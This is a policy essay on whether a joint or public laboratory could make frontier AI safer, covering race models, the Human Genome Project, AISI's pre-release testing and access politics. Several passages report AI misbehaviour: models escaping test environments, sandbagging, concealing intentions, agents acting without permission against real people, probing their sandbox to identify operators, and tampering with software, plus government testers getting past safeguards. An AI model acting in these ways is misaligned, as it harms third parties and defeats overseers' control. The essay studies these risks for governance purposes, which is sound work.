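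Regulation could shield large developers from competition even if everyone involved is sincere. Suppose tests and paperwork cost each developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales, but 10% for one with $200 million. A joint slowdown would also restrict what competitors produce, as an ordinary cartel does. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has led to accusations of regulatory capture, in which an industry turns regulation to its own advantage.

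Hassabis's plan contains a partial answer. It exempts models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities, and any organisation could qualify as a frontier developer by building a strong enough model. The board would include open-source representatives as well as its independent majority. These terms would protect a small company until its models reached the frontier. Just as it became a serious competitor, it would have to meet standards that its main rivals had helped to write and were paying to enforce.

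Public funding and government control would reduce this problem. Amodei's regulator is therefore less open to the charge than limits the companies agree among themselves, though large companies can lobby a government too. Gomez also has a commercial interest, since Cohere competes with the companies he criticises.

### What an inspector could not find out alone

Supporters of a joint laboratory can reply that an inspector without its own researchers and computing power has to rely on what the companies tell it. Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei acknowledged in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Evaluators inside a company see more, but less than its employees do.

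Finding rare failures also takes a lot of computing power. If a model tries to escape in a fraction p of its tasks, the chance of seeing at least one attempt in n independent tasks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3/p. If the model tries to escape once in 10,000 tasks, an inspector would have to run about 30,000 tasks, and some tasks now take a model many hours. Without its own computers, the inspector would have to ask the developer to run the tests or accept the developer's results.

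Supporters of an international laboratory can cite the nuclear precedent, because the IAEA has laboratories of its own. At Seibersdorf, near Vienna, its scientists analyse samples that inspectors bring back, so the agency does not have to accept a country's own measurements. But these laboratories do not build reactors or bombs, and an AI inspectorate could similarly test models without training any at the frontier.

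Having researchers and computers would not guarantee an international laboratory access to companies' models. Britain's AI Security Institute has both, but until October 2026 the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving it early access to their models, CNA reports. Chatham House suggests that a CERN for AI could broker access to several companies' models, but the companies' home government could block that too.

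An inspectorate with a laboratory could check some of the companies' claims even without the newest models. Suppose a developer says a new training method does not teach models to hide their intentions. Inspectors could train two smaller models, one with the method and one without, and compare how often each concealed what it was doing. The result might not carry over to a much larger model, but the inspectors would not have to rely only on evidence the developer had selected.

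## Would a public competitor make the companies more or less careful?

Some supporters of a public laboratory that builds its own models hope it would make the companies more careful. It could set a safer example, and by sharing its technology cheaply it could make finishing first less valuable. Critics expect it to be another competitor in the race. Speed is worth more to a company with rivals, and when one company cuts its spending on safety, the others have a reason to follow. According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, they could keep cutting until even the winner barely benefited.

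### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model, which much later work builds on, of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum µ. Each then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

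Only the winner's AI matters. It works safely with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. The number e measures hostility, from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum µ reflects how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 10, a team that skips every precaution adds only 1 to a score that could be close to 10. If µ is near 0, cutting safety is almost the only way to win, and the teams take no precautions.

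Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With n teams, it depends on what they know:

- If no team knows any capabilities, even its own, they all choose s = µ/(en).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1).
- If every team knows every capability, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

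Safety cannot exceed 1, so a team chooses 1 whenever its formula gives more.

The first formula comes from comparing the expected gain and loss from a small cut in safety, ε. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut only makes its own AI more dangerous, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en).

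In the third case, the leader's safety level cannot exceed Δ/e, because above that level the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake.

### Two teams, then three

In an example with µ = 2, two fully hostile companies (e = 1) have capabilities of 1.6 (Company A) and 1.0 (Company B). If both companies know both capabilities, A chooses a safety level of 0.6 and wins with a 40% risk of disaster. If each knows only its own capability, A chooses 0.8 and the risk is 20%. If neither knows any capability, including its own, both choose complete safety.

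If Company C enters, equally hostile and with a capability of 1.4, A still wins but is less careful. With full information, the risk doubles to 80% because A's lead shrinks from 0.6 to 0.2. If each company knows only its own capability, A's safety falls to 0.53 and the risk rises to 47%. With no information, the risk is 33%.

These results depend on the capabilities chosen. Averaged over all possible capabilities, still with µ = 2, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

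| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Three teams, e = 1 | Three teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 50% | 25% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 32% |

Hostility raises the risk because it makes losing worse. Information raises it because a leader that sees a close rival knows that cutting safety would help, whereas a team that knows nothing cannot tell. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the big risks, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too.

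The last column gives some support to the case for a public laboratory. If a third team's arrival halved everyone's hostility, perhaps because the new team shared the benefits, the risk would be no higher than with two fully hostile teams, and usually lower. In this example, the third team would have to lower hostility from 1 to between 0.6 and 0.7 to offset the risk added by its entry, which is a lot to ask of one laboratory. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, a 2021 paper that builds on the same model, considers having companies promise in advance to share any extraordinary profits from AI, which would also lower the prize but would not require another team.

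Adding teams can reduce the risk. If capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, a larger field is more likely to have a strong and therefore careful winner. With µ = 6 and e = 1, a third team lowers the average risk slightly, from 3.7% to 3.1%.

### Luck and secrecy

The best score does not always win in practice. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states. If k₁ and k₂ are the two scores, the first state wins with probability:

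1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

Here m measures how decisive a lead is in the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 65% chance when m is 6. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, the extreme case, any lead guarantees victory. Risk generally rises with m because a small cut in safety is more likely to change who wins.

Luck also changes the effect of information. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that knowing a rival's capability is more dangerous than secrecy only in very decisive races, where luck matters little. In one example, the threshold is m = 6, where m measures how decisive the race is. In less decisive races openness is safer, mainly because a state that knows it is far behind competes less.

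The American missile programme illustrates this. In 1957 the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly to catch up. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. In the space race, by contrast, both sides could see that they were close, and both hurried. These cases make the mechanism plausible but do not test it.

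In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the loser can also cause a disaster. This makes both sides less careful when hostility is high, since each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. This assumption also seems to fit AI better, since experimental models have escaped from test environments before release. But the model assumes a fixed pair of competitors, so it cannot directly show what happens when a third one enters.

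Other models let developers change speed along the way. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies can move at any speed from a pause to a full race, and disaster becomes possible once the better AI system is more capable than current safety methods can handle. When the companies are level, both pause if they are only slightly past that point and race if they are far past it.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews recent models and reports that secrecy makes this kind of restraint harder. This is the opposite of Armstrong and colleagues' result, probably because a company that has agreed to slow down needs to know whether its rival has done the same. The paper also reports that when a fixed amount of resources is split among more developers, a larger share goes towards speed. A public laboratory could have this effect if it hired researchers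 and bought chips that the companies would otherwise have used.

### A laboratory that cares about everyone

A public laboratory might not mind who builds powerful AI first, as long as it is safe. Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams are equally hostile to one another, but their reasoning also works when levels of hostility differ. When all teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on how much the second team minds losing.

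If a public laboratory with a capability of 1.4 and no hostility took Company C's place, it would not cut its safety to overtake a more careful company, so A would only have to worry about B. The risk would stay at 40% instead of rising to 80%. But A would have to believe in the laboratory's good intentions, which would be difficult if the governments paying for it kept saying they wanted to win.

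If the laboratory has a capability of 2.0, it leads A by 0.4, and its good intentions help much less. If A considers a public victory as bad as a disaster, the laboratory can choose a safety level of only 0.4, because A would overtake it if it were more careful. The risk of disaster is then 60%, higher than if the laboratory had never entered. If A considers losing only half as bad, perhaps because it would get a licence and a share of the profits, the laboratory can choose 0.8 and the risk falls to 20%. The laboratory's offer to the companies therefore matters more than its motives.

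Adding a careful laboratory would also leave the least careful developer in the race, and that developer may matter more than the most careful one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even responsible developers are likely to disagree about what is safe, so the one with the lowest estimate of the danger may decide the outcome.

#### Whether companies would follow its example

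A small game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) helps to show when a good example might work. Two developers each choose to be always safe or always unsafe. If both are safe, each earns 59 points. A developer that is unsafe against a safe rival earns 121.6 points, unless its work ends in disaster, which happens with probability p. Being unsafe therefore pays if:

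(1 − p) × 121.6 > 59

When p is below about 51.5%, a company would take advantage of a careful public laboratory. Between 51.5% and 92.1%, each developer does best by copying the other. Both safe and unsafe behaviour can then last once established, and a trusted public laboratory might help developers settle on safe behaviour. Above 92.1%, companies would behave safely without any example.

The exact percentages come from the points in this game, so they are a poor guide to real companies. But the game suggests that an example would have the least effect on companies that think the danger is small, which are the ones that most need to change.

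#### If it is too far behind to win

With full information, only the two strongest teams affect the risk. A public laboratory with a capability of 0.4 would leave A's lead over B unchanged, so A would be as careful as before. If the companies knew only their own capabilities, A would know there was a third team but not how weak it was, and the risk would still rise from 20% to 47%.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that a weak competitor does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. This probably describes the first years of a laboratory like EFAI, which will be too small to threaten the leading companies. At that size, it would do little harm by racing, and its example would have little influence.

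The laboratory could still do useful safety research. If it found a way to halve how much safety slows a developer down, the leader could be twice as safe without being overtaken. With only A and B in the race, A could then choose complete safety. But if the laboratory also raced as a hostile competitor with a capability of 1.4, A's safety would only rise from 0.2 to 0.4. The risk would be 60%, compared with 40% if the laboratory had never existed. In this example at least, the laboratory does much more good by giving away safety methods without competing than by doing both.

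### The Human Genome Project and Celera

A public project and a private company once raced to read the human genome, the full sequence of about three billion chemical letters in human DNA. The Human Genome Project, funded by governments and charities, began in 1990 and was due to finish in 2005. In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter and his partners announced a new company, later called Celera, that would sequence the genome in three years for much less money. The company was the newcomer, so the case shows how public and private teams affect each other, but not what happens when a public team enters.

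#### Daily release

From 1996, the public Human Genome Project asked its laboratories to put new DNA sequences online within 24 hours. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces this rule to biologists studying a nematode worm, who shared unfinished results to check quality and coordinate their work. Daily release also made it harder to patent gene fragments whose function nobody understood, because a published sequence was no longer new.

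Many laboratories did not fully follow the rule. In 1997 some were releasing data only every three months, and the German programme planned to give German companies three months of privileged access. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, together paid for 90% of the human sequencing. American officials warned Germany that it could not be part of the project on its own terms, and Germany exempted its sequencing laboratories from the privileged-access policy. Even within the public project, then, setting a good example was not enough without money and the threat of exclusion.

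#### How the pace changed

The public project sped up soon after Celera's announcement. Within days, the Wellcome Trust added £110 million to raise the share of the genome it would fund from one sixth to one third. The Sanger Institute's *Wellcome Trust Announces Major Increase in Human Genome Sequencing* (1998) reports the increase and mentions the Trust's concern about commercial competitors. The project then promised a working draft by the end of 2001 and a finished sequence by 2003 (The Scientist, *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003*). In 1999 it brought the draft deadline forward again, to spring 2000 (Sanger Institute, *UK & America accelerate Human Genome Project for year 2000*, 1999).

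Celera was only one cause of the Human Genome Project's acceleration. yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?* notes that the Wellcome Trust was already considering a request to speed up when news of Celera broke. According to Progress Educational Trust's *human genome project ahead of schedule*, the project's leaders credited greater efficiency for the 1999 change, while some researchers credited the race. Robert Waterston, who ran one of the main sequencing centres, later attributed the acceleration to both better machines and Celera, in a talk reported in Russo's *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing*. The project would probably have sped up anyway, but not by as much.

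The public genome project had originally aimed for a nearly perfect sequence, but to move faster it put a draft first and accepted more gaps. It kept its accuracy target and its rule of releasing data daily, and it finished the sequence in 2003. The release rule also helped the project politically. When some people called for an end to federal funding because a company could do the work, the project's leaders told Congress that Celera might not keep its data open.

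Celera published its draft in February 2001, roughly on schedule, but with less data than Venter first proposed. He had projected enough data to cover the genome ten times over, but Celera collected enough for about five and combined it with the public project's data. Waterston, Lander and Sulston, who had all led public laboratories, concluded in *On the sequencing of the human genome* that Celera had not produced an independent sequence. Myers, Sutton and colleagues, who were on Celera's side, published a reply.

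The public project's openness did not make Celera more open either. The company had promised to release data every three months. Kabata and Thaldar (2023) report in *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* that when critics compared this with the public project's daily releases, Venter answered that a company did not have to release anything. Sulston (2002) says in *The Common Thread* that Celera then quietly dropped the promise.

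Both sides therefore gave up some quality or openness for speed, much as the race model would predict. They also reduced their hostility. Celera and the public project announced their results together at the White House in June 2000, after long talks that Myers and colleagues say were partly meant to tone down the rhetoric.

#### What Celera's restrictions cost

Celera could charge for a gene's sequence only until the public project published it. The public project therefore reduced the reward for sequencing a gene first, but did not eliminate it. Drug companies reportedly paid Celera between $5 million and $15 million a year for data they knew would be free by 2003.

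Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, used this arrangement to measure how restrictions affect later research. Celera held 1,682 genes, about 6% of the total, for up to two years. Academics could use the data for free in non-commercial research, but anyone developing a product needed a licence. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene, compared with 2.1 on other genes sequenced in the same year. Diagnostic tests used 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

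Part of this difference may be because public laboratories chose the most medically promising genes first. Williams therefore ran two more tests. One followed the same genes before and after Celera's restrictions ended. The other compared Celera genes that became public in 2002 with those that became public in 2003, since the two groups had looked equally promising beforehand. Together, the results suggest that the restrictions reduced later research and products by about 20% to 30%. Scientists may have lost a year of research to one extra year of restrictions and never made it up.

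Even so, research may well have gained overall if Celera's entry brought the whole sequence forward by more than about six weeks. That is the average delay across all genes from holding back 6% of them for two years. Williams makes a similar caveat and suggests that a lump-sum reward, such as a government payment to Celera for making its genes public, might have been better than the company's restrictions.

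#### Why AI is different

The public genome project reduced what Celera stood to gain mainly by publishing its own data. This was not dangerous, because the likely result was more medical research. Publishing the training methods and weights of the most capable AI models would be unsafe because they can be misused.

Open data also helped Celera catch up. In AI, published training methods might help the second company more than the first and so narrow the gap between them. If Company B's capability rose from 1.0 to 1.4 in the two-company example, the risk with full information would go from 40% to 80%.

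The mistakes were also easier to repair. The public project filled most of the gaps in its draft within about two years, and nobody was harmed in the meantime, whereas a serious accident by the leading AI developer might be impossible to undo. The public project also had an eight-year head start, and its funders controlled much of the field, while a public AI laboratory would probably start well behind the companies.

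## Can safety research be done well outside the companies?

A joint laboratory can give safety methods away only if it can develop them without owning the models. This is easier for studies that need only a customer's account than for those that need the model weights or the records of a training run.

The best evidence comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that has tested frontier models since 2023, often before release. Developers give it access voluntarily.

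### Five levels of access

The table sorts safety research by what researchers need from the company. Activations are the numbers a model computes while producing an answer.

| Access | Example of a research task | What an outside laboratory could learn | What the company risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to a finished model | Ask the model in several languages whether it is an AI | Whether it misleads ordinary users | Copying, because a rival can train its own model on the answers |
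| A version without safeguards | Measure how much the model would help an attacker if nothing stopped it | How dangerous it would be if its safeguards failed | Misuse if the version leaks, or attacks by people who know how the safeguards work |
| Activations and weights | Look for signs that the model is deliberately doing badly on a test | Whether a low score means that it cannot do something or is hiding that it can | Theft of the whole model |
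| Training data and records | Trace a fault to planted documents or a badly chosen reward | Why the fault arose and how to prevent it next time | Disclosure of training methods |
| Models not yet released | Test whether the model would sabotage safety research | New problems, while the company can still fix them | Leaks about future products, and delay |

Most of these tasks resemble work that AISI has done. In June 2026 it published a five-language test of whether AI systems disclose what they are when users ask. It has also compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. With Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, it studied data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in a model's training data. The results suggested that poisoning may be easier than researchers had believed.

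Even at the lowest level of access, outside researchers could clone a model by training another one on its outputs, as Ho and colleagues warned. But any paying customer can try this, so a laboratory that only queries a model adds very little to the risk. Anthropic already has to defend against such copying, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

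Weights need much more protection, because a thief needs only one copy. A company can keep them on its own computers and let the laboratory send in experiments. To look for sandbagging, for example, the researchers could write a program that records the model's activations during a test. The company would run the program and send back only the measurements. The researchers would have to trust that the company had used the right model.

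Training records are harder to share this way, because the information researchers need may be what the company wants to keep secret. If a fault came from an unusual reward scheme, nobody can fully explain the fault without describing the scheme. Chatham House nevertheless lists training data and details of a model's design among the things a CERN for AI would need.

### What AISI has seen and what companies changed

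AISI has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. It studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In late 2024 it published results from pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which it ran with its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

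In spring 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. In June a British minister told the House of Lords that AISI had seen Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

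The most detailed account of this kind of access is OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), which describes how AISI tested the company's protections against biological misuse from May to August 2025. AISI received models without some of their safeguards, prototypes of new safeguards and OpenAI's internal rules on misuse. It could also read the reasoning of the models that monitored conversations for danger. OpenAI switched off the system that would normally have banned the testers' accounts.

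The two teams met roughly once a week. AISI attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI tried again. This produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI fixed faults in its products, changed how it enforced its policies and retrained parts of its monitoring system. It concluded that ongoing work of this kind can be more valuable than a single test before release.

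Anthropic made a larger change after government testers found a way of disguising harmful requests that its filters missed. It redesigned its safeguards to deal with the underlying weakness instead of blocking only that method, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The company had given the testers its own list of known vulnerabilities, so they did not have to start from nothing.

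The time AISI's experts needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The experts still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. The companies also used other testers, so AISI cannot take all the credit for the improvement.

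These accounts come mostly from the companies, but NIST, the American agency that includes CAISI, also attributes the improvements to government testing. A bigger limitation is that the companies changed filters, monitors and product settings, but neither describes changing how it trained the main model. Replacing a filter takes fairly little effort, whereas retraining a model might take months. This record is therefore only weak evidence that a company would act on an outsider's finding about a problem such as deception.

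### Losing researchers and learning late

Ho and colleagues feared that a joint laboratory would draw safety researchers away from the companies. They thought that the best research might need close contact with developers, and that companies need enough experts of their own. Chatham House adds that researchers who work outside the companies may be less able to monitor risks as they arise.

AISI's recruitment partly supports this objection. Its chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. But Ho and colleagues expected the problem to shrink if safety work became separate from developing models, and the two have begun to separate. METR and Apollo Research, for example, specialise in assessing other organisations' models, so a researcher who leaves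 a company can now stay quite close to the frontier.

The objection about delay has become more serious. Chatham House pointed out that even when a company publishes its safety concerns, outsiders learn of them later than the company does. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, AISI warned the British prime minister in a letter on 30 November 2026 that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. Governments could therefore learn very late what AI can do.

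AISI has also struggled to build tests fast enough. It spent five months on its hardest hacking exercise, which simulates the computer network of a company with valuable research. AI solved the exercise the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours. A laboratory that waited to see a new model before designing tests for it would probably finish them after the next model had arrived.

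#### Dual posts

The dual appointments that Ho and colleagues suggested would shorten the delay but create conflicts of interest, which politicians have started to notice. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a committee chair raised one case with the AI minister. The chair of ARIA, a British public research funding agency, also had a senior role at Anthropic.

AISI's independence is part of its value. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes AISI's researchers as working away from the conflicts of interest they would face in industry. A dual post with a company still makes sense for someone developing a new way to look inside models, but not for someone judging whether that company's model is safe.

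#### Secure work at the company

Working on a company's premises has proved a better reply. OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors allow this and cover unfinished models. Anthropic also gave METR an early, unreleased version of the model behind Mythos 5.2. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, that version was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

This arrangement also avoids sending a dangerous model to a second site that may be less secure. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had acted without permission against real people and organisations during one of its routine hacking tests. In a separate experiment, an agent confined to an AISI test environment worked out the institute's name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Such an agent might also find a developer's secrets. AISI has since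 tightened its security, and the companies have had similar accidents.

#### Older models

Interpretability researchers can now get the weights of fairly recent models without asking anyone. AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

The real delay is longer, because companies use new models before releasing them. If a company uses a model internally for three months, a laboratory that relies on open weights will be seven to ten months behind the company's staff. This delay is acceptable for developing tools, which researchers can later try on newer models.

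Using only older models is much less acceptable for discovering new kinds of failure. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra tampered more often than earlier OpenAI models with software that other people rely on. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. Researchers without newer models would have been slow to notice either change.

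### Pay, computers and AI agents

A joint laboratory would have to recruit from the same small group of people as the companies. AISI's total budget is at most £660,000 per member of technical staff, and that has to cover salaries, other employees, equipment and everything else. Companies can also pay in shares, which no public body can offer. Chatham House expects that working behind the frontier would also deter some researchers, and says a public laboratory would need to compete with industry on incentives.

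Public bodies can offer more computing power than their budgets suggest. AISI has priority access to British public machines worth more than £1.5 billion. That sum would buy roughly 20,000 Nvidia superchips at about €80,000 each, the price CFG used for its European laboratory. This is far fewer than in the private clusters under construction in early 2025. AISI also has to share the British machines with other users, so its researchers almost certainly have far less computing power each than those at a leading company.

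Testing a model takes less computing power than training it, but the amount used still affects the results. When AISI raised the usual limit on how much computing power an AI agent could use, the agent's measured ability changed. A laboratory with too few chips could therefore conclude that a model is safer than it really is.

AI agents may soon matter more than either pay or chips. Inc. Russia gives these figures from AISI's letter:

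- In August 2026 Claude models did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, under human supervision. In February the figure was below 1%.
- The average OpenAI researcher directs agent work equivalent to nearly six eight-hour days every day, compared with about half a day at the start of the year.
- In September OpenAI's agents would have cost about twice as much at list prices as its researchers' pay, not counting shares.

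Much of this rests on the companies' own estimates, but METR, an outside group, estimated that AI had made Anthropic's research about 1.9 times as fast, according to thezvi. At that rate, a company does in six months what would otherwise take more than 11.

A public laboratory can buy agents too, and AISI already uses frontier models to look for security faults in its own systems. But agents are expensive. If AISI paid 100 researchers an average of £100,000 each and spent twice as much on agents as on researchers, as OpenAI would at list prices, the agents would cost £20 million a year, almost a third of AISI's budget. The developer can also run its own models for less than it charges customers, and can use the newest ones months before customers can. Early access would therefore give a public laboratory both new models to study and better agents to help study them.

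### How Britain lost early access and got it back

Anthropic gave American organisations access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before launching it on 1 September 2026, but did not give it to AISI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not given access to any organisation outside the United States.

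Anthropic reportedly skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1. This might have been an isolated decision, because AISI had recently tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Critics still saw a weakness in the voluntary arrangement. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute that depends on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

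Later in September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the American government had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, an official said that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". That policy is hard to reconcile with AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra, unless the American government had already finished its own review of the model.

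A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was in New York that week to propose a leading role for AISI in making AI safe, and President Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

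The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had withdrawn its request, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan had lobbied for the change and said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

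Narayan, the minister, was confident about testing the current models but less confident about the future. Narayan said that anyone who relies on "someone else's technology" has to be realistic about how long an agreement will last (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Access has continued so far, and AISI tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it in November.

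The interruption lasted about six weeks, counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1. That is short by the standards of government policy, but the two companies released at least four models in that time.

### Access that depends on the home state

Anthropic, at least, appears to have complied with the White House's request, but the White House can also issue orders. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the export controls that the commerce secretary imposed on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

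An order like that would cut off foreign researchers even if they worked securely at the company. If a joint laboratory had 200 researchers, ten of them American, all working in guarded rooms at a developer's office in San Francisco, the other 190 would lose access on the same day. Giving them dual posts at the company would not help, because the order applied to employees as well.

Britain was also in a stronger position than most countries. It is a close American ally, and the United States had something to gain from British testing because AISI is much better funded than CAISI, which The Star reports was due to receive only about $10 million in 2026. A joint laboratory with 20 member countries would probably include some that American officials trust less, and those officials might worry that a secret shared with one member would reach all the others.

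Newton-Rex wants governments to make independent tests compulsory. That would stop a developer from refusing a test, but its home state could still block one. If British law required a test before sale and American law prevented the developer from handing over the model, the developer could not sell it in Britain. A contract has the same weakness, because a company cannot promise to break its own country's export rules.

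An agreement with the home state would be more useful. It could let American testers examine each model first for a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, after which the laboratory would receive the model unless a named official refused in writing. That would address the reason the White House gave in September. The United States would surely insist on a right to refuse on security grounds, as CERN's members have, but it would have to use that right openly and separately for each model.

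The laboratory could also employ American citizens in the United States to test restricted models and send only their findings abroad. AISI and CAISI already publish some tests together, including a July 2026 test of the Chinese model Kimi K3. But the other member countries would have to accept results they could not check, much as they do now with the companies.

Research on open-weight models is the safest from political interference, because no government can recall weights that a laboratory has already downloaded. Two of the strong open-weight models in AISI's comparison, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, come from Chinese developers. A laboratory run by America's allies can therefore study the internals of those models freely, but may need the US government's permission to study those of American models.

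## Could a joint laboratory change when and how companies release models?

Even with good researchers and good access to models, a joint laboratory could affect a release only if a company or government acted on its findings. Without legal power, it could set an example with its own models, write tests that companies adopt, attach conditions to something companies want, or advise governments that can pass laws. Each route has several steps, and if any step fails, the company's decision stays the same.

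### Four routes to a release decision

| Route | Steps from the laboratory to the company's decision | Step most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Example | The laboratory releases its own models carefully and publishes what this cost. Customers, staff or investors ask a company to do the same. The company delays or restricts a model. | The company accepts a delay that its rivals do not |
| Tests | The laboratory develops a test and shows that it predicts real harm. Companies run it on unreleased models. They decide in advance what a bad score will lead to, and they keep to that. | Companies commit themselves to acting on a bad score |
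| Conditions | The laboratory offers computing power, contracts or membership. A company accepts rules on releases in return and obeys them when they become expensive. | The company needs the offer enough to accept |
| Advice | The laboratory reports a danger and a remedy. A government with power over the company puts the remedy into law. The company complies. | The government acts |

Companies have set examples themselves, with limited effect. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, whose headline suggests that Meta did not slow down. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought the pause could guide how developers handle safety concerns in future, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first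 in AI safety standoff* (2026). In The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Andrew Freedman of the safety group Fathom calls the effort genuine but expects its length to depend partly on market pressure. A public laboratory does not face that pressure, so it can more easily be careful, but this difference also gives companies an excuse to ignore its example.

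A joint laboratory could get companies to use its tests fairly easily, because OpenAI and Anthropic already let outsiders examine unreleased models and a good free test would save them work. But each company decides how to respond to a bad score, and can change its mind. A standards body like the one Hassabis proposes could remove that discretion by requiring models to pass.

Attaching conditions to computing time works best with developers that are short of chips. EUROPA's consortium accepted open-science rules in exchange for time on European supercomputers, but frontier developers have far more computing power than any public laboratory is likely to offer. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises the American government a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research, so in this case the public body depends on the company's computers.

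Government contracts might be a better offer. Suppose a new model will add $10 billion a year to a company's revenue, or about $27 million a day. Waiting 30 days for the laboratory's tests would cost about $820 million in sales, and waiting seven days about $190 million. If the member governments offered a total of $300 million in extra contracts, the company might accept the shorter wait but not the longer one. The wait would cost almost nothing if the laboratory could test the model while the company finished its own checks. Governments could therefore buy early access much more easily than a right to stop a release.

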